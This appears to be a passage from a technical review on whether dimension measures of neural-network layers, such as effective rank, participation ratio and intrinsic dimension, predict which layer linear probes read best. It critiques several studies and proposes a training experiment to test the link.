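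The variance-based measures may do worse when they give less weight to low-variance directions. Effective rank is the exponential of an entropy, and taking an exponential doesn't change which layer is highest, so the entropy row must come from a different version of the spectrum, perhaps eigenvalues instead of singular values. If it uses eigenvalues, the results get steadily worse as that weight falls, from singular-value effective rank through entropy and PR to stable rank. This would fit the evidence that low-variance directions carry much of what a probe can read.

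The researchers' method of computing the spectrum may also have made PR perform worse. Their definition uses the singular values of the vectors without first subtracting the mean. If their code also skips this step, PR partly reflects how far the mean lies from the origin.

Intrinsic dimension (ID) did worst of the measures in the table. This is evidence against the strict claim that accuracy is highest at the layer where ID peaks. It doesn't contradict Cheng and colleagues, who found that accuracy in decoders levels off somewhere within a broad ID peak. *A Comparative Study of Label-free Representation Quality Metrics in Deep Learning* (2026) points out that some unreliability is expected from measures that ignore the task.

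### The Stable Geometry Index

Batra and colleagues add four terms to compute their Stable Geometry Index, then select the layer where the index is highest. They first rescale most of the quantities used in these terms so that each runs from 0 to 1 across the layers of a given model on a given dataset.

- **Residual structure, up to 1 point.** A power law would make the logarithm of each singular value fall in a straight line against the logarithm of its position in the ranking. The term is $(1-x)^2$, where $x$ is the rescaled quality of this fit.
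- **Capacity, up to 2 points.** This is $Z(1+Z)$, where $Z$ is the rescaled effective rank on a logarithmic scale.
- **Stability, up to almost 3 points.** The condition number is the largest singular value divided by the smallest nonzero one. A low value earns credit twice, once for its size and once for its position among the layers. The TwoNN estimate of ID supplies the rest of the term.
- **Depth, up to 1 point.** This term is proportional to $d^4(1-d)$, where $d = l/L$, and is highest four-fifths of the way through the network.

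The paper describes the first term inconsistently. In the formula and the explanation beside it, the term rewards a poor fit to a power law, but in a summary in the appendix, it rewards low error.

The index gained 1.20 of the 3.00 points that a perfect choice would have. The researchers give a 95% confidence interval of 0.85 to 1.54, which is probably too narrow because the 383 evaluations involve only about 190 separate choices of layer, all from 12 models. The linear probe and the MLP use the same activations, so they share the same chosen layer.

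Removing the capacity term reduced the gain to 0.00, while removing any other term left a gain of 0.72 to 0.94. Effective rank is therefore essential to the index, although it gains only 0.45 points when used alone. Multiplying stability by depth instead of adding them gave a loss of 0.17 points, so the way the terms are combined also matters.

The paper's measurements show a high effective rank in the best layers for only one of the three tasks. The table gives the average difference in each term between the best layer and the last layer. A positive number means the best layer scored higher.

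| Task | Evaluations | Capacity | Residual | Stability | Depth | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-text classification | 191 | 0.15 | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.26 | 0.70 |
| Sentence-pair classification | 144 | −0.22 | 0.00 | −0.09 | 0.54 | 0.23 |
| Sentence similarity | 48 | −0.72 | −0.23 | −0.17 | 0.71 | −0.41 |

For sentence pairs and similarity, average effective rank was lower at the best layer than at the last. For sentence pairs, the best layer had the higher total, but without the depth term the last layer would have led by 0.31 points. For similarity, the last layer had the higher total even with the depth term.

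Batra and colleagues call the depth term weak, but it always counts against the last layer. In a 12-layer model, the term is 1 for layer 10, 0.39 for layer 6 and 0 for layer 12. Without this term the index gained 0.73 points, so its other terms contribute something. But the paper's tables include no rule based on depth alone, such as always probing the layer at 80% of the depth. That rule needs no texts, and the index would have to beat it to show that the geometry is worth computing.

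The index has no fitted coefficients, but the researchers compared different versions of the formula on the same 383 evaluations that produced the main result, so the index's gain on new models and tasks could be smaller. In a separate check on four larger models, the index gained 5.11 points on DeBERTa-v3-large, 4.96 on Mamba 2.8B, 2.78 on XLM-RoBERTa-large and 0.89 on Qwen3.5-4B. These gains are encouraging, but the check has only 57 evaluations, and three of the four models are larger versions of models in the main study.

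On 191 evaluations, the layers chosen by the index scored 69.7 on average, while a weighted mix of all layers, with weights learned from labels, scored 68.3. This lead is less impressive than it looks, because the last layer alone scored 69.2. The mix could have matched that score by putting all its weight on the last layer, so its lower score suggests a problem with how the weights were learned.

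### Effects of model, pooling and task

The index helped least in decoders, which are the focus of most interpretability research, gaining 0.11 of a possible 1.60 points. Batra and colleagues tested four decoders, the largest with 494 million parameters, and only on multiple-choice questions. All 25 models in their main study have fewer than 600 million parameters.

Even this small test may be weaker than it appears. Half of the 48 decoder evaluations use what the paper calls the CLS token. In BERT, this is a special first token whose vector can depend on the whole text. If the researchers used the first token in the decoders too, later words could not affect the probe's input, and its accuracy would hardly depend on the layer.

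The best layer also depends on how a researcher turns many token vectors into one. Across all 25 models, the best layer was in the first third of the network in 61.1% of cases with averaged token vectors, and in the last third in 66.8% of cases with the CLS token. Averaging probably lets a probe use information about individual words that is already present in early layers, whereas the CLS token first has to collect information from the rest of the text.

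The best layer was in the middle third only 9.8% of the time for single-text classification and 40.2% of the time for sentence similarity. For single-text classification, probing the middle of the network, as is generally advised, would therefore usually have missed the best layer, although a middle layer might still have scored almost as well.

Pooling can matter more than the choice of layer. With the same model, dataset and probe, averaging the tokens beat the CLS token in 96% of classification comparisons, by 8.3 points on average. A perfect choice of layer would have added only 3.00 points in the main encoder test.

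### Decoders whose best layers lie in a valley

In decoders, the layer with the highest variance-based dimension may be a particularly poor choice. In *Layer by Layer*, Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2025) tested vectors from every layer of models including Pythia, Mamba and BERT on 32 tasks from a standard benchmark for text embeddings. On nearly every task, an earlier layer beat the last one, with average improvements of 2 to 16 percentage points. The best layer was often near the middle.

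They also computed seven measures that need no task labels. Three describe the spectrum: the entropy over the tokens of one prompt, the entropy over the average vectors of many prompts, and effective rank. A fourth, curvature, treats a text as a path from one token's vector to the next and averages the angle between successive steps:

$$\bar{C} = \frac{1}{n-2}\sum_{k=1}^{n-2} \arccos\left(\frac{v_{k+1}\cdot v_k}{\lVert v_{k+1}\rVert\,\lVert v_k\rVert}\right), \qquad v_k = z_{k+1} - z_k$$

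where $z_k$ is the vector of token $k$ and $n$ is the number of tokens. A low value means that the path is smooth.

The remaining three measure invariance, which here means whether two damaged copies of the same text still have similar vectors. The researchers made the copies by splitting words and adding typing errors. InfoNCE measures how well one copy can be matched to the other among many texts. LiDAR compares the spread between texts with the spread between copies of the same text. DiME uses entropy to compare true pairs of copies with random pairs.

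In Pythia, prompt entropy dipped deeply in the middle of the network, around the layers that did best on the tasks. BERT's entropy stayed high throughout, and Mamba's varied less across layers than Pythia's. An image model trained to predict the next patch also had an entropy dip and its best accuracy in the middle layers. In four image models with other training objectives, accuracy rose all the way to the final layers.

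Choosing the layer with the highest entropy would therefore fail in Pythia, and choosing the one with the lowest would come closer. Valeriani and colleagues' results suggest a similar rule, which is to choose a layer where ID reaches a minimum. *Does Representation Matter?* (2024) reports a correlation of −0.43 between entropy in Llama 3 8B's middle layers and performance on MMLU, which is consistent with favoring low entropy.

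This doesn't show that compression makes these layers good, because a massive activation alone can produce such a valley. One of Skean and colleagues' results fits this explanation. Entropy fell sharply only after the outputs of attention and the MLP were added to the residual stream, where an outlier would persist. The valley also covers most of the network in many decoders, so knowing where it is barely narrows the choice of layer.

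The tasks may also favour layers with less irrelevant variation. Only 10 of the 32 are ordinary classification tasks. Most of the others compare texts by the distance or angle between their vectors, and irrelevant directions harm such comparisons far more than they harm a linear probe.

Skean and colleagues compared Llama 3 8B with two versions that other researchers had fine-tuned to produce better text embeddings. Both were less sensitive to typing errors than the original, but one had higher prompt entropy and the other had lower.

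Across the layers of Pythia 410M, all the measures correlated strongly with task performance, with the strongest correlations for DiME, curvature and InfoNCE. In BERT, the strongest were for LiDAR and the entropy over many prompts. However, any two curves that change smoothly with depth can correlate strongly even if they are unrelated. In Pythia, LiDAR and DiME also correlated negatively with performance, although high scores on both are supposed to indicate good representations. A researcher without labels would not know whether to choose the layer with the highest or the lowest score.

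The theory that accompanies these measures also contains an error. Skean and colleagues state that effective rank, computed from singular values, is never larger than the exponential of the spectrum's entropy, computed from eigenvalues. The inequality goes the other way. The mistake doesn't affect the measurements, but it removes part of the argument for treating the measures as versions of one quantity.

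### A peak just before an outlier appears

A model of DNA shows how an effective-rank peak can arise without marking where concepts can be read. Tai's (2025) master's thesis, *Cross-Species Antimicrobial Resistance Prediction from Genomic Foundation Models*, uses the 32-layer model Evo to predict whether bacteria resist antibiotics. To choose a layer, Tai ran 4,000-token stretches of DNA from fifty genomes through Evo and repeated the measurements with ten random seeds.

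Effective rank rose to about 1,600 at layers 9 and 10, then collapsed at layer 11. At the same layer, the largest activations jumped, the vectors of a few tokens became much longer than the rest, and results began to vary more between seeds. Tai chose layer 10 because it was the deepest layer before these changes.

This is a sensible way to avoid the large rounding errors that very large activations cause in Evo's low-precision number format. But Tai found the same jump and collapse with artificial sequences, including a single repeated letter and randomly shuffled DNA, so the boundary doesn't depend on meaningful content. In language models, by contrast, the ID peak that Cheng and colleagues found disappeared when they shuffled the words.

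Tai's resistance predictions all use layer 10, so they cannot show whether another layer would have been better. They do show that the results depend on how the tokens are handled. On one group of species absent from training, a nearest-neighbour classifier had a Matthews correlation coefficient (1 is perfect, 0 is no better than chance) of 0.148 with simple summary statistics over all tokens and 0.753 with a method that preserves local patterns. On another group of unseen species, the simple statistics worked better for most classifiers.

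The same rule would often pick a layer that is too early in a language model. Stopping just before the outlier would mean probing layer 1 in Mistral 7B and layer 6 in Qwen3. Both are well before the middle third, where Hoang and colleagues usually found the best probe accuracy.

### Predicting probe accuracy from circuits

Dimension might fail to select layers because it contains no information about the concept. In *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) tested a predictor that does. They trained linear probes for toxicity, sentiment, reasoning and truthfulness at every layer of Gemma 2 2B. For each probe, they traced which internal features raised its score on a given prompt and drew a graph with these features as nodes and their influence on one another as edges.

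They then summarised each graph with 35 statistics, such as its density and how concentrated the influence was in a few nodes, and averaged each statistic over prompts. An ensemble of decision trees used these averages to predict the probe's accuracy, with a Spearman correlation of 0.91 and an $R^2$ of 0.84. The most accurate probes tended to have graphs in which a few strong features had most of the influence. The pattern was weaker in Llama 3.2 1B.

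The baseline used only depth. It predicted each probe's accuracy as the average accuracy of the other probes at the same layer. Its correlation was 0.08 and its $R^2$ was −0.19, which is worse than predicting the same accuracy for every probe. A dimension profile computed on general text shares the baseline's main limitation, because it also gives each layer one value for all concepts. However, the baseline is easy to beat, because it also misses that some concepts may be harder to read than others at every layer.

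The correlation of 0.91 may also overstate how well the method would work for a new concept. Palit and colleagues kept all the data for each concept at a given layer in either the training or the test set, but they did not hold out whole concepts. The predictor could therefore train on toxicity at layers 14 and 16 and then be tested on it at layer 15. From about layer 12 onwards, graphs at neighbouring layers shared most of their features, so the predictor could have done much of the task by interpolating between layers.

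The paper's graphs require labels, because each one starts from the direction of a trained probe. The paper suggests that graph structure could indicate how well a layer represents a concept without a probe, but anyone who has labels can measure accuracy directly, and training a simple probe at each layer takes little computation. *Uncovering the Latent Potential of Deep Intermediate Representations* (2026), for example, fits a ridge regression, which has an exact solution, to the labels at each layer. It then adds layers that explain what the layers already chosen have missed.

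## Experiments that change dimension through training

If dimension and readability rise and fall together across layers, a researcher can use dimension to pick a layer. This correlation doesn't show that high dimension makes concepts readable, because a third factor could produce both. For example, as attention brings in more context, a token's vector may vary along more directions and also carry more concepts. Removing the trend with depth from both curves doesn't rule out a shared cause that acts at particular layers. Testing the causal claim requires changing a layer's dimension and checking whether readability changes there.

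### What an intervention has to hold fixed

The easiest intervention is to edit a trained model's activations, but this doesn't show whether a network that learns to use fewer directions ends up with less readable concepts. Stretching the activations can change PR without affecting the best linear accuracy, as the theory section showed. Deleting a dominant direction can raise PR even though it removes information.

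The change in dimension therefore has to happen during training. The altered and unaltered models need the same architecture, the same data and about the same overall quality, and they must be compared at the same layer so that depth stays fixed. The hardest requirement is to change dimension and little else, because a new training objective usually alters several properties of a layer.

### The dimension profile of a small model

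*Off-Axis, On Purpose* (Oskin, 2026) comes closest to this design. Oskin trained dozens of models the size of GPT-2 small (12 layers, a residual stream of width 768 and 125 million parameters), each on about 8.9 billion tokens of web text. Five of the nine baseline runs, which differed only in their random seed, produced a usable model.

In the usable baselines, PR fell to about 10 in the middle of the network and rose to 70 or more at the last layer. The paper also gives a baseline figure of 24, or "about twenty-five", for the "concept phase". That figure is an average over layers 0 to 6 and over the five runs, while 10 is roughly the low point of the profile. For the average to be that high, some early layers must have a PR well above 24.

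A PR of 10 also means that no direction holds more than about 32% of the variance. The dip is therefore much milder than the valley in the published GPT-2 models, where one component can hold 90%. Oskin does not mention massive activations or report PR with outlier tokens removed, so it is unknown how much these contribute to the dip.

"Concept phase" refers to the direction of the residual stream, not to what a probe can read. Oskin uses the logit lens to convert each layer's output into word scores, then measures the angle between those scores and the model's final scores. At 90°, the output contributes nothing towards the final prediction. Attention's outputs stayed between 75° and 96° at every layer. The MLPs' outputs stayed near 85° until the last four layers, then fell to about 55°. On average, the model's final prediction became the logit lens's top choice at layer 9.2 and remained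 so in later layers.

Oskin's explanation for why the middle layers work away from the output directions is that attention averages vectors from different tokens, which would blur together any predictions those vectors already contained. To test this, he rotated the vectors that attention averages by 10° towards the output directions. This raised the prediction loss 64 times as much as a random rotation of the same size. When each token kept its own rotated vector, without averaging, the ratio was only 1.05. The experiment is good evidence that averaging causes the damage, but Oskin acknowledges that his broader explanation of the middle layers is an inference from it.

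If he is right, that would help explain why linear probes can read the middle layers better than the logit lens can, but it leaves open whether dimension matters.

### Pressing every layer towards the answer

Oskin then trained models with a penalty on layers that point away from the final prediction. The first version penalized layers whose word probabilities under the logit lens differed from the final ones. As he strengthened the penalty, accuracy on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, dropped from 27.1% to 14.2%, and perplexity rose from 19 to 28.

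The second version constrained only the angle. If $\tilde z^{(l)}$ are the word scores decoded from layer $l$, centred over the vocabulary, and $\tilde z$ are the final scores, the penalty is

$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{\alpha}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L} \mathbb{E}\left[\left(\cos\angle(\tilde z^{(l)}, \tilde z) - \cos\theta_l\right)^2\right]$$

where $\alpha$ sets its strength and $\theta_l$ is the target angle, here 0° at every layer. This version cut the average PR of layers 0 to 6 from 24 to 14, with a range of 9 to 21 across the six usable runs. Average LAMBADA accuracy was 25.8% and perplexity 19.5, both within the range of the usable baselines. So was the score on BLiMP, which tests whether a model prefers the grammatical sentence in a pair, at about 80%.

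These models differ from the baselines in much more than dimension. The MLPs added 9,103 to the score of the predicted word, compared with 255 in the baselines, and attention subtracted 8,113. These two contributions nearly cancelled, and the remainder determined the answer. If concepts had been harder to read with a probe in these models, it would have been unclear whether the lower PR or this cancellation was responsible.

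### Rotations that change the dimension

A different target produced models with a higher dimension. Oskin set the target angle to 90° for layers 0 to 5 and 0° for layers 6 to 11, which exaggerates what the baselines do on their own. With the penalty alone, six of eight runs failed. He then inserted a rotation between the two halves of the network, chosen at random before training and never updated. The dense form, $R = Q^\top R_{90}\,Q$, uses a random orthogonal matrix $Q$ to mix all 768 coordinates around a quarter-turn $R_{90}$. The sparse form only swaps neighbouring coordinates and flips a sign, turning $(x_1, x_2)$ into $(-x_2, x_1)$.

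| Training | Usable runs | Mean PR, layers 0–6 | LAMBADA accuracy | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 5 of 9 | 24 | 26.6% | 19.2 |
| All layers at 0° | 6 of 15 | 14 (9–21) | 25.8% | 19.5 |
| 90° then 0°, no rotation | 2 of 8 | 4–22 | 16.1–23.7% | 20.6–33.0 |
| 90° then 0°, sparse rotation | 9 of 9 | 30 (17–56) | 26.0% | 19.2 |
| 90° then 0°, dense rotation | 7 of 8 | 54 (42–64) | 25.7% | 19.3 |

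A rotation changes neither PR nor the best linear accuracy at the point where it acts, so the differences in PR must come from how the other layers adapted to it during training. The following layers can largely undo the sparse rotation by relabelling coordinates, which they cannot do with the dense one.

The two rotations give the cleanest comparison because both groups had the same angle targets. The dense group had nearly twice the PR of the sparse group and almost identical quality, though the ranges of PR overlap. The dense group's worst run scored 22.6% on LAMBADA, below every usable baseline, and the group's average BLiMP score of 79.8% was just under the baseline range of 80.0% to 80.8%.

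### Benchmark quality is not readability

In these small models, average PR in the first half of the network ranged from 14 to 54 across the usable groups, with little change in perplexity or benchmark scores. The results don't show whether readability changed with dimension, because Oskin never trained probes for labelled concepts in the altered models. LAMBADA and BLiMP test the model's output, so a concept could become harder to read at layer 4 without affecting either score if later layers recovered it or the tests didn't depend on it. Oskin also warns that lost directions might matter at larger scale or on other tasks.

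His treatment of failed runs limits the result further. He averaged only the usable runs, which he selected by PR at the end of training as well as by perplexity. Screening by PR probably made no difference for the baselines, because all four excluded baseline runs had a perplexity of at least 21.6 and no usable one exceeded 19.65. But he also excluded two runs with all layers at 0° even though they finished training, and the paper doesn't give their perplexity. The standard also varied, since he counted one run without a rotation as usable with a perplexity of 33.0.

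The exclusions leave out the range where dimension might matter most. Some of the failed baselines had a PR below 5, and another had a PR above 130 in the middle layers. In the usable run with a perplexity of 33.0, PR stayed near 2 through the first four layers, and the residual vectors grew to 114 times the baseline's length. Very low dimension may have harmed these models, or unstable training may have caused both the low dimension and the poor performance.

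### Comparisons between networks

In *On the Relationship Between Representation Geometry and Generalization in Deep Neural Networks*, Yadav (2026) reports much stronger links between dimension and accuracy, but these come from comparing different networks. Yadav computed PR just before the final classification step in 52 image classifiers trained on ImageNet. After controlling for the number of parameters, PR correlated with accuracy at 0.75 when measured on images from CIFAR-10, a smaller dataset, and at 0.67 when measured on ImageNet images.

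In eight text encoders fine-tuned to classify sentiment, the correlation was −0.96. The number of classes could explain the reversal. ImageNet has 1,000 classes, whose centres can spread over hundreds of directions, while the centres of two sentiment classes differ along only one. Yadav also studied 15 decoders but did not measure their accuracy. The correlation of 0.69 reported for them is between output PR and the logarithm of output PR divided by first-layer PR. Output PR appears in both quantities, so some correlation is built in.

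Even a perfect correlation between dimension and probe accuracy across networks would not be enough to identify the best layer to probe within one network. Suppose model A's layers have PRs of 10, 20 and 30 and probe accuracies of 80%, 78% and 76%, while model B's have PRs of 40, 50 and 60 and accuracies of 90%, 88% and 86%. Model B has higher dimension and higher accuracy, yet the best layer in each model is the one with the lowest dimension. The speech models that Aldeneh and colleagues tested show a similar pattern.

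Yadav's interventions don't fill the gap either, because they were made after training. They change the activations that enter the final classifier in three networks trained on CIFAR-10. Adding Gaussian noise raised PR in ResNet18 from 9.8 to about 229 and lowered accuracy by only 1.5 points, from 86.8%. In DenseNet121, noise of the same strength lowered accuracy by 75.7 points. Yadav attributes this to the network's many skip connections, but the noise was added after all of them, just before the classifier.

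Across the three networks and all noise levels, the change in PR correlated at −0.94 with the change in accuracy, which Yadav interprets as causal. But noise obscures the signal as well as spreading the variance, so the experiment cannot show that the change in dimension caused the loss of accuracy. DenseNet121's collapse also strongly influences the pooled correlation.

Yadav lowered PR by keeping only the top principal components. With nine of ResNet18's 512 components, PR was 8.1 and accuracy fell by at most 0.15 points. With eight, PR was 7.4 and accuracy fell by about 3 points. This may be because the centres of ten classes span up to nine directions, so removing one makes some classes harder to separate. Lowering PR by 2.4 from the original 9.8 thus did more damage than raising it by 219, because the damage depended on the information each change removed or obscured.

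Even the positive correlation across networks may depend on how they were trained. ResNet18, ResNet34 and DenseNet121 each appear twice in the study, trained on CIFAR-10 to different levels of accuracy. In all three, the more accurate version had less than half the PR of the other. ResNet18, for example, had a PR of 4.1 at 94.4% accuracy and 9.8 at 86.8%.

### Penalties that spread or concentrate the variance

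Other researchers have trained models with direct penalties on the covariance matrix. Arefin, Subbaraj and colleagues (2024), in *Seq-VCR*, suspected that low entropy in the middle layers prevents transformers from storing the intermediate results of a calculation. Their penalty is

$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{Td}\sum_{i=1}^{T}\sum_{k=1}^{d}\left[\lambda_1\max\left(0,\, 1-\sqrt{C_{i,kk}+\eta}\right) + \lambda_2\sum_{j\neq k} C_{i,kj}^2\right]$$

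where $C_i$ is the covariance at token position $i$ over a batch of $T$-token texts, $d$ is the number of coordinates, $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ are weights and $\eta$ is a small constant. The first term penalises coordinates with a standard deviation below 1, and the second penalises correlations between coordinates. If every variance were exactly 1 and every correlation zero, PR would equal $d$.

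Applying the penalty while fine-tuning GPT-2 small raised entropy in the middle layers, and accuracy on multiplying two four-digit numbers rose from 25% to 52%. On five-digit numbers, accuracy stayed at zero with the penalty alone. It reached 99.5% when the researchers also inserted two pause tokens, which carry no content but give the model extra positions to compute in. With pause tokens alone, accuracy was also zero.

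This is the best evidence that raising dimension can help a model perform a task. However, Arefin and colleagues measured the accuracy of the model's answers and did not test whether a probe could read the carried digits from the middle layers. They also computed entropy over the tokens of a single sequence without centring, and one massive activation can drastically lower entropy computed this way. Part of the rise in entropy could therefore come from a weaker massive activation.

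*Stable Anisotropic Regularization* (2023) found that the opposite change, concentrating variance, tended to improve performance across three language models and nine fine-tuning tasks. Its penalty can concentrate variance or spread it more evenly, depending on the sign of one coefficient. The two results may differ because a classifier can discard variation that a multiplication has to keep. They give no reason to expect that higher dimension always helps.

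### Fine-tuning on brain scans

One study does report probe scores from before and after training changed a layer's dimension. In *Abstraction Induces the Brain Alignment of Language and Speech Models*, Cheng, Vaidya and Antonello (2026) fine-tuned layer 9 of WavLM, a speech model, to predict the brain responses of people listening to stories. After fine-tuning, the layer predicted the responses better, its intrinsic dimension (ID) was higher, and linear probes recovered more semantic content from it. Emily Cheng also led the 2024 study of ID peaks.

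However, the fine-tuning targeted brain responses rather than ID, so learning richer features could have raised ID and readability separately. To test whether high ID is enough for good prediction, Cheng, Vaidya and Antonello turned words into random features with no learned language structure and increased the number of features. The correlation between predicted and measured brain activity levelled off at about 0.04, even with an ID above 150. Layers of trained models exceeded 0.1 with a lower ID. They conclude that high ID is probably a by-product of learning rich features. They also call high ID necessary for good prediction, but the random features test only whether it is sufficient.

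Their measurements on language models are further evidence of a link. In six OPT and Pythia models, linear probes for grammar and meaning did best around the ID peak. The 2024 study had used MLPs for most such tasks. During the training of Pythia 6.9B, the ID peak moved between layers before settling at layer 13, which was also the best layer for predicting brain scans. The architecture never changed, so layer number alone cannot explain where the peak lies, but training also changes almost everything else about a layer. The link was weaker for linear measures of dimension, so these results provide less evidence about PR.

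### The missing experiment

None of these studies sets the dimension of chosen layers during training and then measures how well probes read labelled concepts there. Models of the size Oskin used would be large enough for a first test. A penalty such as

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{dim}} = \beta\left(\ln \mathrm{PR}_l - \ln D^*\right)^2$$

would push layer $l$ towards a target dimension $D^*$, with $\beta$ setting the strength. The penalty is cheap to compute, but the estimate of PR would have to combine many batches, because each of Oskin's contained only 16 texts.

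Researchers could use the penalty to place the peak at layer 3 in one group of models, layer 6 in another and layer 9 in a third. A control group would be trained with the same penalty, but with each target set to the baseline's own PR. Using at least ten seeds per group would help separate the effect from chance. The researchers should set the rule for excluding failed runs before training and base it only on perplexity.

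The model could satisfy this penalty by stretching one direction, perhaps in a single outlier token, without giving up any useful directions. A probe can ignore the stretched direction. Oskin had a similar problem when he tried to make models store their activations along axes he had chosen, because a simple version of his penalty rewarded them for inflating a single direction. Leaving outlier tokens out of the penalty would only partly fix this. Another set of models should therefore have a hard limit, a projection that forces the whole residual stream through $k$ dimensions at the chosen layer. If the hard limit reduces readability and the PR penalty does not, the number of available directions matters and PR is a poor measure of it.

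Each model needs its own probes, trained after the intervention. In two of Oskin's baselines with different seeds, the directions that held the same concepts were about 90° apart, no closer than chance. *Refit the Probe* (2026) reports that a quantity can survive in pretrained models after researchers delete the direction from which a probe read it. An old probe would then fail even though the concept was still readable. The penalty on the probe's weights also needs tuning, since one poor setting in that paper cut accuracy at a layer from 97.8% to 41.8%.

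Probing a few hundred concepts, each with ten labels per class and again with thousands, would cover the cases distinguished in theory. If dimension itself makes concepts readable, the best layers for probing should move with the imposed peak even when labels are plentiful. If they move only when labels are scarce, dimension affects how easily a probe learns rather than what the layer makes available. If they stay where they are in the control group, the link between dimension and readability in ordinary models probably has another cause.

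An easier start would be to train probes at layers 0 to 6 of the 27 usable models in Oskin's baseline, 0° and rotation groups. The 16 models with rotations are the most informative, because they share angle targets but their PRs range from 17 to 64.
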